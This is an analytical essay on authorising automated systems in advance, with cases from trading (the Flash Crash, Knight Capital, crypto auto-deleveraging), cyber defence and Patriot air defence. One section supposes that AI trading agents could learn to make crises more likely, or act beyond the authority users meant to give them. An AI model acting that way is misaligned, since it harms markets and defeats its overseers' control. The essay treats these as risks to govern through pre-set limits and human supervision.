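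The US thresholds were set by trial and error. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their industry advisers, recounts that the first thresholds, in 1988, were fixed in points and equal at the time to falls of 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, the same number of points came to represent a much smaller percentage fall. In October 1997, trading stopped after a fall of about 4.5 percent, then closed for the day when the fall reached about 7 percent. Exchanges decided the thresholds were too sensitive and changed them to 10, 20 and 30 percent. They lowered them to the present levels after a 9 percent fall in 2010 failed to trigger a halt.

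A *kill switch* immediately cancels all of one firm's unfilled orders. The EU rules require algorithmic traders to have one, and the firm has to decide beforehand who may use it and when. The switch does not undo completed trades, and clients whose orders it cancels may be left holding shares they wanted to sell.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, to protect a shareholding against falling prices. The program was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* takes this detail from a joint report on the crash that followed, published by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures.

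The program followed a policy, chosen in advance, that based its sales on trading volume without regard to price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If volume then tripled because nervous traders were passing contracts back and forth, it would sell 5,400, even in a collapsing market. A minimum price would have stopped the selling, but it would also have left the fund's investors partly unprotected. The policy put those investors ahead of the market's stability, whether or not anybody at the fund thought of it that way.

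The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same minutes the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent. The fall did not trigger a market-wide halt, because the lowest threshold was then 10 percent and did not apply after 2:30 p.m. At 2:45:28 a control at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the joint report (quoted in Drum 2010). The program kept selling until 2:51, as prices recovered.

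CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing of the recovery supports this, although one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. Five seconds is enough for a trading program to reprice its orders but far too short for most people to work out why the market is collapsing, so the pause mainly gave other machines time to respond.

Meanwhile the crash had spread to individual shares, some of which traded at one cent. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60 percent away from those just before the worst of the fall. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, according to the joint report. If a share had been worth $40 before the fall, someone who sold it at $15 would get it back, but someone who sold it at $17 would not. A buyer who paid $15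 and quickly resold at $35 could lose money, because the purchase would be cancelled while the resale stood, and the buyer would then have to pay about $40 for a share to deliver.

The officials who chose 60 percent had hours to think, but they also knew who had won and who had lost. CME Group called for uniform standards, set beforehand, for cancelling trades. Traders would then know which trades could be cancelled, and officials would find it harder to favour a particular firm.

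Exchanges can still treat the same kind of trade differently. During the four US market-wide halts of March 2020, some trades went through after a halt had begun. The Working Group reports that options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them under their obvious-error rules. CME's staff halted futures by hand about a minute after each breach of the halt threshold, and let stand all of the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

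### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order traces the error to the previous week, when a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router. The eighth still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it back on. The program should have stopped once it had filled an order, but a change in 2005 had disabled the counter that tracked this. It generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

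Knight's staff had warnings from 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. By the opening, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the name of the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders. Knight's monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old program too.

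Knight's staff had enough time to stop the router, since forty-five minutes is about a thousand times as long as drivers took on average to take back control of an automated car. But Knight had not told them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting it would have meant failing customers with ordinary orders, which is a hard decision for a technician to make alone in an emergency. Knight could have made that decision in advance by setting how large an unexplained position had to be before it would stop serving customers. The market access rule already required a firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders automatically, but Knight had none.

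Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, so this was mainly a failure of competence, but it also affected other people. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so anyone else who traded them in those minutes got a better or worse price by luck. A kill switch would have limited the damage if someone had used it promptly, but Knight would still have had to deal with whatever it had already bought and sold. By the end, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

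### Whose winnings pay for other people's losses

*Auto-deleveraging* on crypto exchanges settles the whole tradeoff without a person deciding anything at the time. It applies to perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price that never expire. Traders can make bets much larger than the money they put up, and the ratio of the two is their *leverage*. The exchange normally closes a losing bet before the trader's money runs out. If the price moves too fast for that, the loss exceeds the trader's money, and an insurance fund pays the difference. If the fund is also empty, the exchange closes winning bets on the other side.

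According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), exchanges handling well over 95 percent of trading choose which winning traders' positions to close with a ranking that BitMEX, an early crypto exchange, had introduced by 2016. Each trader's score is profit multiplied by leverage, and the exchange starts with the highest scores. The closures are irreversible. Conventional clearing houses also share out losses that a defaulting member can't cover, but people generally manage the process and courts can settle disputes.

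Suppose three winning traders each hold a position of 100, and the exchange must close 75 in total. The numbers are invented.

| | Trader X | Trader Y | Trader Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Leverage | 10 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Profit | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| Ranking score | 50 | 27 | 60 |
| Closed under the ranking | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Closed in proportion to position | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Closed by a ceiling on leverage | 50 | 25 | 0 |

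Under the ranking, the whole burden falls on Z, the most cautious of the three, because Z's large profit outweighs its low leverage. Z may also own the coin and have bet against it as insurance. If the exchange closes that bet during a crash, Z still has the coin but not the protection. The ceiling, known as *water-filling*, lowers any leverage above a certain level (here 5) to that level, so the burden falls on the riskiest positions.

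Chitra argues for proportional cuts. He proves that, under some technical conditions, only this rule keeps larger winners ahead of smaller ones, works the same way at any scale, and gives traders no advantage from splitting a position between accounts. A rule that ranks traders can wipe out the one at the top and leave an almost identical one untouched. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) instead treats the cuts as a way to minimise the exchange's risk.

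Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, prove that these aims conflict. Proportional cuts are the most equal in percentage terms, and water-filling leaves the exchange with the least risk. They describe a family of rules between the two:

1 − e^(−kL′) = λ(1 − e^(−kL))

L is a trader's leverage before the cut and L′ is the leverage afterwards. λ is the same for every trader and makes the cuts add up to the required total. As k approaches zero, the rule becomes proportional, and as k grows, it approaches water-filling. With k at 0.2, the three traders in the example would lose about 33, 25 and 17. An exchange could use past crashes to find how much risk it can tolerate, then choose the most equal rule within that limit.

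The largest test of auto-deleveraging so far came on 10 October 2025, when a crash emptied insurance funds at several exchanges. Hyperliquid, an exchange with public records, closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Schlegel and Mamageishvili replayed the first large batch of closures in each of 18 markets under different rules, always closing the same total.

| Rule | Inequality of percentage cuts | Possible further loss, compared with water-filling |
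|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closures | 0.834 | $1,099,300 |
| Water-filling | 0.735 | $0 |
| In between (k = 1) | 0.386 | $159,700 |
| Proportional | 0 | $1,324,800 |

The first measure is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone loses the same percentage. The second is the total loss that traders' own money would not have covered at each market's worst price over the next 24 hours. Hyperliquid scored badly on equality because it completely or almost completely closed 12,333 of the 12,378 positions it touched, while most traders lost nothing. The rule in between was both more equal and safer, so the need to keep the exchange solvent does not fully explain Hyperliquid's ranking. The replay assumes that traders left their remaining positions alone, which few would do in a crash, and it leaves out later rounds of closures.

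*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that an exchange's decision about how much to take from winning traders is separate from its decision about which of them to take it from. Chitra estimates that losing traders on Hyperliquid fell about $100 million short, and that the exchange took $45 million to $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed to. These estimates rely on a reconstruction from public data. After criticism of an earlier version, Chitra changed his method to count only lost profits and exclude the money traders had put up themselves.

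The exchange could reply that its traders accepted a published rule. That is a fair answer to someone who knew the ranking and made a highly leveraged bet, but a weaker one to a cautious trader like Z, who could not know how many people would be ahead in the queue or how much the exchange would need.

### Whether stopping is neutral

A halt applies to everyone at once, but it affects traders differently because it keeps them in whatever position they happened to hold. Someone who sold a minute earlier has cash, while someone who needs to sell to meet a payment has to wait and risk a lower price afterwards. In the asking rule, a halt is therefore a fallback whose value differs between traders. Some investors may also be able to sell during the halt. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) notes that US funds holding Korean shares may keep trading while Seoul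 is closed, though their prices can drift away from the value of the shares.

A halt can also change behaviour before it begins. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model investors who know that a halt is near. Being unable to trade is risky for them, so some sell before the halt. The price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

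In January 2016, China's new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move in the main index and for the rest of the day after 7 percent. On 4 January, the market reached the second threshold seven minutes after reopening from the first halt. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before the full-day halt locked them in. On 7 January it took one minute, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. The regulator suspended the breaker that day. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it did more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

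*Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million observations from those days. It found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared a threshold, and that the effect was stronger for the full-day halt. This fits the explanation that people fear being trapped, since a longer halt would trap them for longer. The evidence from index futures is more mixed. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that volatility and the chance of a fall stayed stable near a halt, but that sudden price jumps became more likely.

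The US evidence is disputed. The Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7 and 13 percent thresholds in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell by just over 6 percent and then recovered some of the loss, and on the four days with halts it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13 percent. The WFE, the exchanges' global industry body, also found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts. Both groups represent the exchanges that run the breakers, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. Chen and colleagues studied futures data from 2013 to 2020, including the many days without a halt, and found that volatility and trading both rose as the market approached a threshold, with volatility rising faster the closer it got.

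These findings are easier to reconcile if a halt's effect depends on its design. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart in a market with large everyday swings, and crossing the second stopped trading until the next day. In the United States, crossing the 7 percent threshold stops trading for 15 minutes. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen advises regulators to set thresholds well outside a market's normal movements and to look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts, while the Working Group believes they calmed it. Nobody can rerun those days without the halts to find out, but even a halt that calms prices imposes a risk on people who need to sell.

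### AI trading agents

Regulators have started to consider trading software that learns its own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. A model might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists risks of AI agents, including that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. FINRA suggested that brokers consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents can do.

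FINRA's advice covers AI agents of every kind. Nobody can approve each order from an agent that trades within microseconds, so firms have to rely mainly on the restrictions for such agents. An agent could also learn where the halt thresholds are. If it learned that selling just before a halt was profitable, it could strengthen the magnet effect without anyone at the firm intending it.

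## Pre-authorised responses in cyber defence

When security software finds signs of an intruder on a computer, it can cut that computer off from the network within seconds. People may need hours to decide whether it should, since others may depend on what the computer does. Many organisations therefore decide in advance which defensive actions the software, or the analyst on duty, may take without asking anyone.

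### How much time defenders have

Security companies track *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to spread from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and 27 seconds for the fastest. In one intrusion, data theft began four minutes after the break-in, according to TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’* (2026). The Russian news report *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) puts the average breakout time in 2018 at almost two hours, and describes a 2026 campaign against medical organisations in Argentina in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it.

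Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This much-quoted figure doesn't show that damage follows 22 seconds later, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant, the Google business that collected the data, says more cautiously that a handover "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds. Some intruders also act slowly. Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and in espionage cases the median was 122 days.

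Defenders often respond much more slowly than attackers move. In September 2026, AI agents broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose mostly volunteer researchers warn others about security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) reports Symantec's finding that DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin its response and needed nine more hours to contain the threat. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), DIVD credits its staff and the earlier division of its network into separate segments with stopping the attackers from getting deeper. Segmentation is a precaution that works without anyone having to make a decision during the attack.

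Twenty-nine minutes is far longer than a self-driving car has to react. An analyst who is awake could review the evidence and decide what to do in that time, but may not have permission to do it. Computer Weekly's *The year that speed changed cyber security* (2026) describes an unnamed financial firm in Sydney whose software raised the alarm within minutes. The firm's rules required an executive to approve any major isolation of its systems, and the attack had spread before approval arrived. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, had encrypted critical systems less than 90 minutes after the break-in.

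Such a firm could give the authority to the analyst on duty, who would be fast enough for an average intrusion, or to the software, which is the only option fast enough for a 27-second one. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen recommends letting software isolate machines, block traffic and revoke suspicious access automatically within thresholds that leaders have approved. Companies that sell security products and advice have an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but DIVD is a non-profit, and its own timeline also suggests that the problem is urgent.

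Authority to act is useless, though, if nobody notices the attack. The security expert David Kennedy, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, described AI agents that stole a customer's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. The customer noticed about four and a half hours later.

### Deciding by class of action

Containing an attack usually interrupts legitimate activity. Isolating a machine protects the rest of the network but stops whatever the machine was doing for its users. Blocking an internet address may keep out hundreds of innocent people along with the attacker, because mobile networks often put many customers behind one address. Evidence of an attack also tends to improve as the attack proceeds, so a defender who waits for certainty may act too late to contain it.

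A large healthcare network in New Zealand chose to act on weak evidence. According to Computer Weekly, its security centre had authority to lock down parts of the network as soon as suspicious logins appeared on several critical systems at once. The centre used that authority in July 2025 and contained a real intruder, though some of the activity that triggered the lockdown turned out to be harmless. The leadership judged the disruption trivial compared with the damage the intruder could have done. Patients and nurses might have disagreed if the lockdown had reached an operating theatre.

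Nobody can list every attack in advance, but a security team has only a limited number of possible responses. An organisation can sort these by how easily it can undo them, whether they affect anyone else's systems, and which services they interrupt.

| Action | Can the defender undo it? | Who else is affected? | Who should decide during an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Yes, if the block expires by itself | Anyone sharing the address | Software |
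| Isolate a staff laptop | Yes, in minutes | Its user | Software |
| Isolate a machine that runs a service | The disconnection, yes; its effects, perhaps not | Everyone who relies on the service | Software, within limits set by the people who run the service |
| Install a patch | Only if the old version can be restored | Users, if the patch is faulty | Software for a small batch, then wider after checks |
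| Shut down a whole service | Yes, but users lose the time | All users | A person on duty with authority to do it |
| Change other people's machines | Often not | Strangers who haven't agreed | A court or the owner |

The first two actions are easy cases. A mistaken block may shut out many people, but only until it expires, and wrongly isolating a laptop delays one person's work. Waiting for approval makes little sense when a delay could expose the whole network. Shutting down a whole service is a harder case because it can do as much damage as the attack, but a smaller action may make it unnecessary. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups to prevent recovery. Software that cuts off the backup store at the first sign of trouble protects the organisation's ability to recover and interrupts almost nobody.

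The sorting must also account for quantity. Isolating one laptop is a minor inconvenience, but isolating 5,000 would shut down the company, and an attacker who knew the rule might try to provoke that. A sensible authorisation therefore includes a ceiling, such as 20 machines an hour, above which the software must get a person's approval. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* similarly recommends starting with narrowly limited actions and widening them as confidence in the software grows.

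### A hospital isolates a monitoring computer

Suppose a hospital's security software finds signs of malware on the computer that shows nurses the heart rate and oxygen level of every patient on a ward. If the software isolates the computer, the monitors at each bedside still sound their own alarms, but a nurse at the desk could miss one. If the software leaves it connected, malware could spread and shut down the systems used for medical records, laboratories and other wards.

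The hospital can compare these harms by estimating how many patients, on average, each choice would seriously harm. Let I be the harm from the interruption, S the harm if the machine is infected and stays connected, and R the harm that remains if it is infected and the software isolates it, since the infection may already have spread. If p is the probability that the infection is real, leaving the machine connected does an expected harm of pS, and isolating it does I + pR. Isolation is the lesser harm when

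p > I / (S − R)

With invented values of I = 0.02, S = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.4, or 5 percent. In intensive care, where a missed alarm is more dangerous, the value of I might be 0.2, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. If the hospital can send an extra nurse to an ordinary ward within two minutes, the value of I might fall to 0.004 and the threshold to 1 percent. Preparing for the interruption therefore lets the software act on weaker evidence.

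The hospital also needs to know how often an alarm means a real infection. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 such machines is infected on any given day, and that the alarm goes off on 95 percent of infected machines and on 1 in 1,000 clean ones. Among a million machines, 100 are infected and set off 95 alarms, while the clean ones set off about 1,000. Only 95 in 1,095 alarms, or 8.7 percent, are real. That is above the threshold for an ordinary ward but below the one for intensive care, so the software should isolate the machine only on the ordinary ward, even though more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

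A third, better option is for the software to cut every connection except the one to the bedside monitors, so that nurses keep their display. This interrupts much less, but if the infection is real, it could reach the monitors.

| Action | Harm on an ordinary ward | At p = 8.7% | Harm in intensive care | At p = 8.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave connected | 0.5p | 0.043 | 0.5p | 0.043 |
| Keep only the link to the monitors | 0.002 + 0.2p | 0.019 | 0.02 + 0.2p | 0.037 |
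| Isolate completely | 0.02 + 0.1p | 0.029 | 0.2 + 0.1p | 0.209 |

Partial isolation is now the best response to a single alarm in both places. Complete isolation is better on the ordinary ward only when p is above 18 percent, and it is never better in intensive care, even if the infection is certain. A committee that debated only the original threshold would have missed the option of partial isolation.

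Doctors and nurses are the right people to estimate I, and the security team can estimate S, R and the reliability of the alarm. They could measure some of this in a drill, with extra staff present, by disconnecting the display and timing how long nurses take to respond to a bedside alarm. Devitt suggests slowing fast systems in simulation so that people can work through each decision, and the hospital could do this with a recording of an earlier attack. The result would be a short table with a permitted action for each combination of ward, time of day and strength of evidence. The software would page the senior nurse whenever it acted, and the nurse could reconnect the machine.

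Reconnecting it takes seconds, but nobody can reverse a cardiac arrest that the ward missed in the meantime. An organisation that sorts actions by reversibility has to consider what happens to people while the action is in force, as well as how quickly it can restore the equipment. The calculation also gives equal weight to harm to patients on the ward and harm to patients elsewhere. Intensive care staff may well object to that, and the hospital has time to hear them before any attack.

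### The CrowdStrike outage

Defensive automation can do more damage than an attacker. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of its customers' operating systems and regularly receives small files describing newly observed attacks. The company used to send these files to all customers at once because speed matters. On 19 July 2024 it sent one containing an error that crashed Windows computers. An automated check had approved the file because of a bug in the check.

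CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't receive the correction, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later reported disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they measured, though CrowdStrike disputed their methods.

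CrowdStrike could withdraw the file centrally, but that only helped machines that were still working. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have spared the rest. The other 99 percent would have gone without the new protection for that hour, about twice the average breakout time. For most files, that is a small risk compared with crashing all the computers at once. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such files.

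### Cleaning up other people's machines

Defenders sometimes find thousands of infected computers whose owners don't know about the infection. Cleaning them would protect the owners and anyone whose computer might be infected next. It would also mean changing strangers' property without permission, and a mistake could break a machine that somebody depends on. Computer crime laws in many countries forbid private firms from doing this.

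In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to remove PlugX, a program that hackers backed by China had used to steal information, from about 4,258 US computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to make the program delete itself. The FBI first confirmed that the deletion commands worked, did not affect the computers' normal functions and did not collect their contents. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired in early January 2025. Internet providers then told the owners.

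The operation took months, which was acceptable because the infections were old and a few more weeks made little difference to most owners. A court that approves such a plan can examine the tests and limit what the FBI does, which it could not do if a program automatically entered a stranger's computer within seconds. Attackers also commonly work through innocent people's machines, so a program that struck back automatically would often hit another victim. There is therefore a strong case against letting software take such actions on its own, even when the deadline is short.

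### Automatic patching

A *patch* corrects a flaw in software, ideally before anyone uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have less time to patch flaws than they used to. Infosecurity Magazine reports an estimate from the Zero Day Clock project that the average time from the publication of a flaw to the first attack using it fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already using rose from 32 to 43 days.

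The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued a directive in June telling federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. Agencies must fix the most urgent ones within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. They rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control the flaw gives them. CISA has decided in advance when speed matters more than careful scheduling. Three days still leaves an agency time to test a patch on a few machines first.

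Sometimes even a day is too long to wait. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who broke into the first victim less than four hours after setting up a workspace and eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. It recommends approving temporary restrictions in advance, so that a defender can limit access to a vulnerable service while the patch is being tested. Such a restriction is easier to reverse than a patch, though users may lose part of the service.

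AI can now write patches as well as install them. The rules banned human help in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task, low enough that the main limit on automatic patching becomes whether anyone can trust the patches.

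Ghanem warns that a model may miss its own mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of a model's patches are faulty, and the program that checks them misses 20 percent of the faults in other people's patches. If it missed the same share of the model's faults, 2 percent of the model's patches would be faulty and still pass. If the checker is a similar model and misses 60 percent of those faults, the figure rises to 6 percent. Ghanem measures this problem by the ratio of the two figures, here 3. A ratio of 1 means the checker is independent. Using several different models helps only partly. Conventional testing tools and mathematical proofs don't share a model's error patterns, but they can't show whether the software was designed to do the right thing.

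### A proposal to set the limits of autonomy

Ghanem proposes that a named, accountable person approve an *action envelope*, the set of actions that software may take at speed. Only people may change the envelope. The software acts within it under a supervisor who can stop it, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. The software must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take that action if there is no time to wait.

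How much autonomy an action gets depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action can be reversed, how little time there is to act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind the action. Software may sort alerts by itself. It may block an address if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a working machine if the organisation has tested automatic restoration; otherwise, a person must approve the isolation.

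This is a useful way to organise the decisions, and it matches most of the table of actions above. But it has a weakness in the hospital case, where automatic restoration may bring the monitoring computer back perfectly and do nothing for a patient harmed while it was offline. Ghanem does require the consequences to be bounded, but leaves each organisation to decide how much harm counts as low or high, which is the hospital's hardest choice. Ghanem is also inconsistent about reversibility, calling it the defining property of actions inside the envelope although the formal rule also admits urgent actions that have only an independent check. None of the five properties covers who owns the affected machine, so actions beyond one's own network need a separate rule.

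Ghanem claims that when software can repair a flaw in seconds, human approval is "not a safeguard but a bottleneck" and organisations will remove it. They do have an incentive to, and Booz Allen's advice points in that direction. But the article gives no count of organisations that have removed approvals, and the firm in Sydney kept its approval step even though it was too slow to be useful. Outages can also lead companies to slow down, as CrowdStrike did with its own releases after the July 2024 outage.

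Requiring approval also stops some attacks. Fidelis Security describes an intrusion in which the attacker, who said they had used AI agents, tried to plant a backdoor by changing a company's configuration files. The attempt failed because a second person had to review any change. The company didn't need that change quickly, so the wait hurt only the intruder. The argument that approval is a bottleneck is much stronger for actions that stop an attack in progress, because every minute of waiting helps the attacker.

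Ghanem's framework keeps human approval for sensitive changes when there is time for a proper review. For large numbers of urgent actions, Ghanem expects that auditing a sample would catch more mistakes than asking people to approve each one, because the approvers would stop checking carefully. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by increasing the number of actions and seeing whether approvers still catch the same share of errors.

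## People who supervise a running system and can stop it

An organisation that doesn't approve each urgent action in advance can still have a person watch the system and stop it. This arrangement, called "human on the loop", seems to offer both speed and human control, because the system doesn't wait for approval. The degree of control depends on whether the person can notice a mistake and act before the harm occurs.

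### What a veto can still prevent

A human in the loop and a human on the loop differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work either way. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it won't fire unless an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Someone who reviews the shot the next day can change the rules for later shots but can't undo that one.

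A supervisor's *veto window* runs from when they can first see what the system is about to do until nobody can prevent it. The supervisor's whole response has to fit within that window. If the window is too short, the supervisor can stop only later actions. Operators of the Patriot missile system get a little extra time because they can abort a missile in flight.

If a system takes r actions a second and the supervisor needs t seconds to stop it, it takes about r × t actions before it stops. Knight Capital's faulty router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Disconnecting it ten seconds after the first bad trade would have prevented more than 99 percent of the trades, but about 15,000 would still have gone through. The power to stop a system is therefore much less useful when the first action does all the damage than when a mistake repeats. For example, a supervisor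 who sees a self-driving car hit a cyclist can only take the rest of the fleet off the road.

### Four conditions for real supervision

A supervisor needs time to act, information that doesn't come only from the system, authority to intervene, and a safe state the system can return to. Liu and Xu include time in their account of meaningful human control, citing a definition that requires people to make informed choices soon enough to influence the system.

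A supervisor who sees only the system's conclusion has no independent information to check it against. If a screen shows a hostile missile, for example, the operator needs another radar, a flight plan or a radio call to find out whether the object is really a friendly aircraft.

A supervisor's authority to overrule a system has to exist in practice as well as on paper. Liu and Xu say that a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect. But doctors may still find it easier to accept a warning they don't believe. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning could lead to unnecessary treatment, but to reject it the doctor must document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and the patient could come to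 harm if the tool was right.

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on when a supervisor stops them, which is easy to overlook. A driverless taxi can usually pull over, but a missile battery under attack has no equivalent, because holding fire lets a real missile land. Deciding whether to veto a shot is therefore a moral choice between the risk of killing a friendly pilot and the risk to everyone the battery protects. An operator with only seconds to decide is badly placed to weigh those risks for the first time.

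### Choosing modes and zones before an attack

Air defence crews make many of their most important decisions before any target appears, including which mode to use. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. In its early guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

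That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to approve each step. But Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, and Hawley complains that it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. They control the system mostly by deciding when to switch that mode on.

Crews of US warships with the Aegis air defence system write rules beforehand, called doctrine statements. These set which objects the system may engage, based on features such as speed, height, direction and distance, and whether it needs approval first. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that fits the rule unless somebody stops it. The rules resemble the authorisations that Devitt proposes working out before deployment.

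An Army briefing from July 2003, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also recommended that safe areas for friendly aircraft be designated in advance. These areas protect pilots but may give an enemy who finds one a safer way in. Commanders can settle part of this tradeoff before the battle, when they have time to weigh it, rather than leave it all to an operator who has no time to do so while watching a fast-moving dot.

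### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not respond to the crew's electronic identification signal, most likely because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

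The Patriot crew had a minute, far longer than the driver of an automated car gets, and the authority to fire or hold, but they lacked independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. No one had loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them.

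The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the jet's flight path was about to change. If the missile had been real, though, waiting could have killed them. US investigators found that the crew had fired in what they perceived as self-defence, within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

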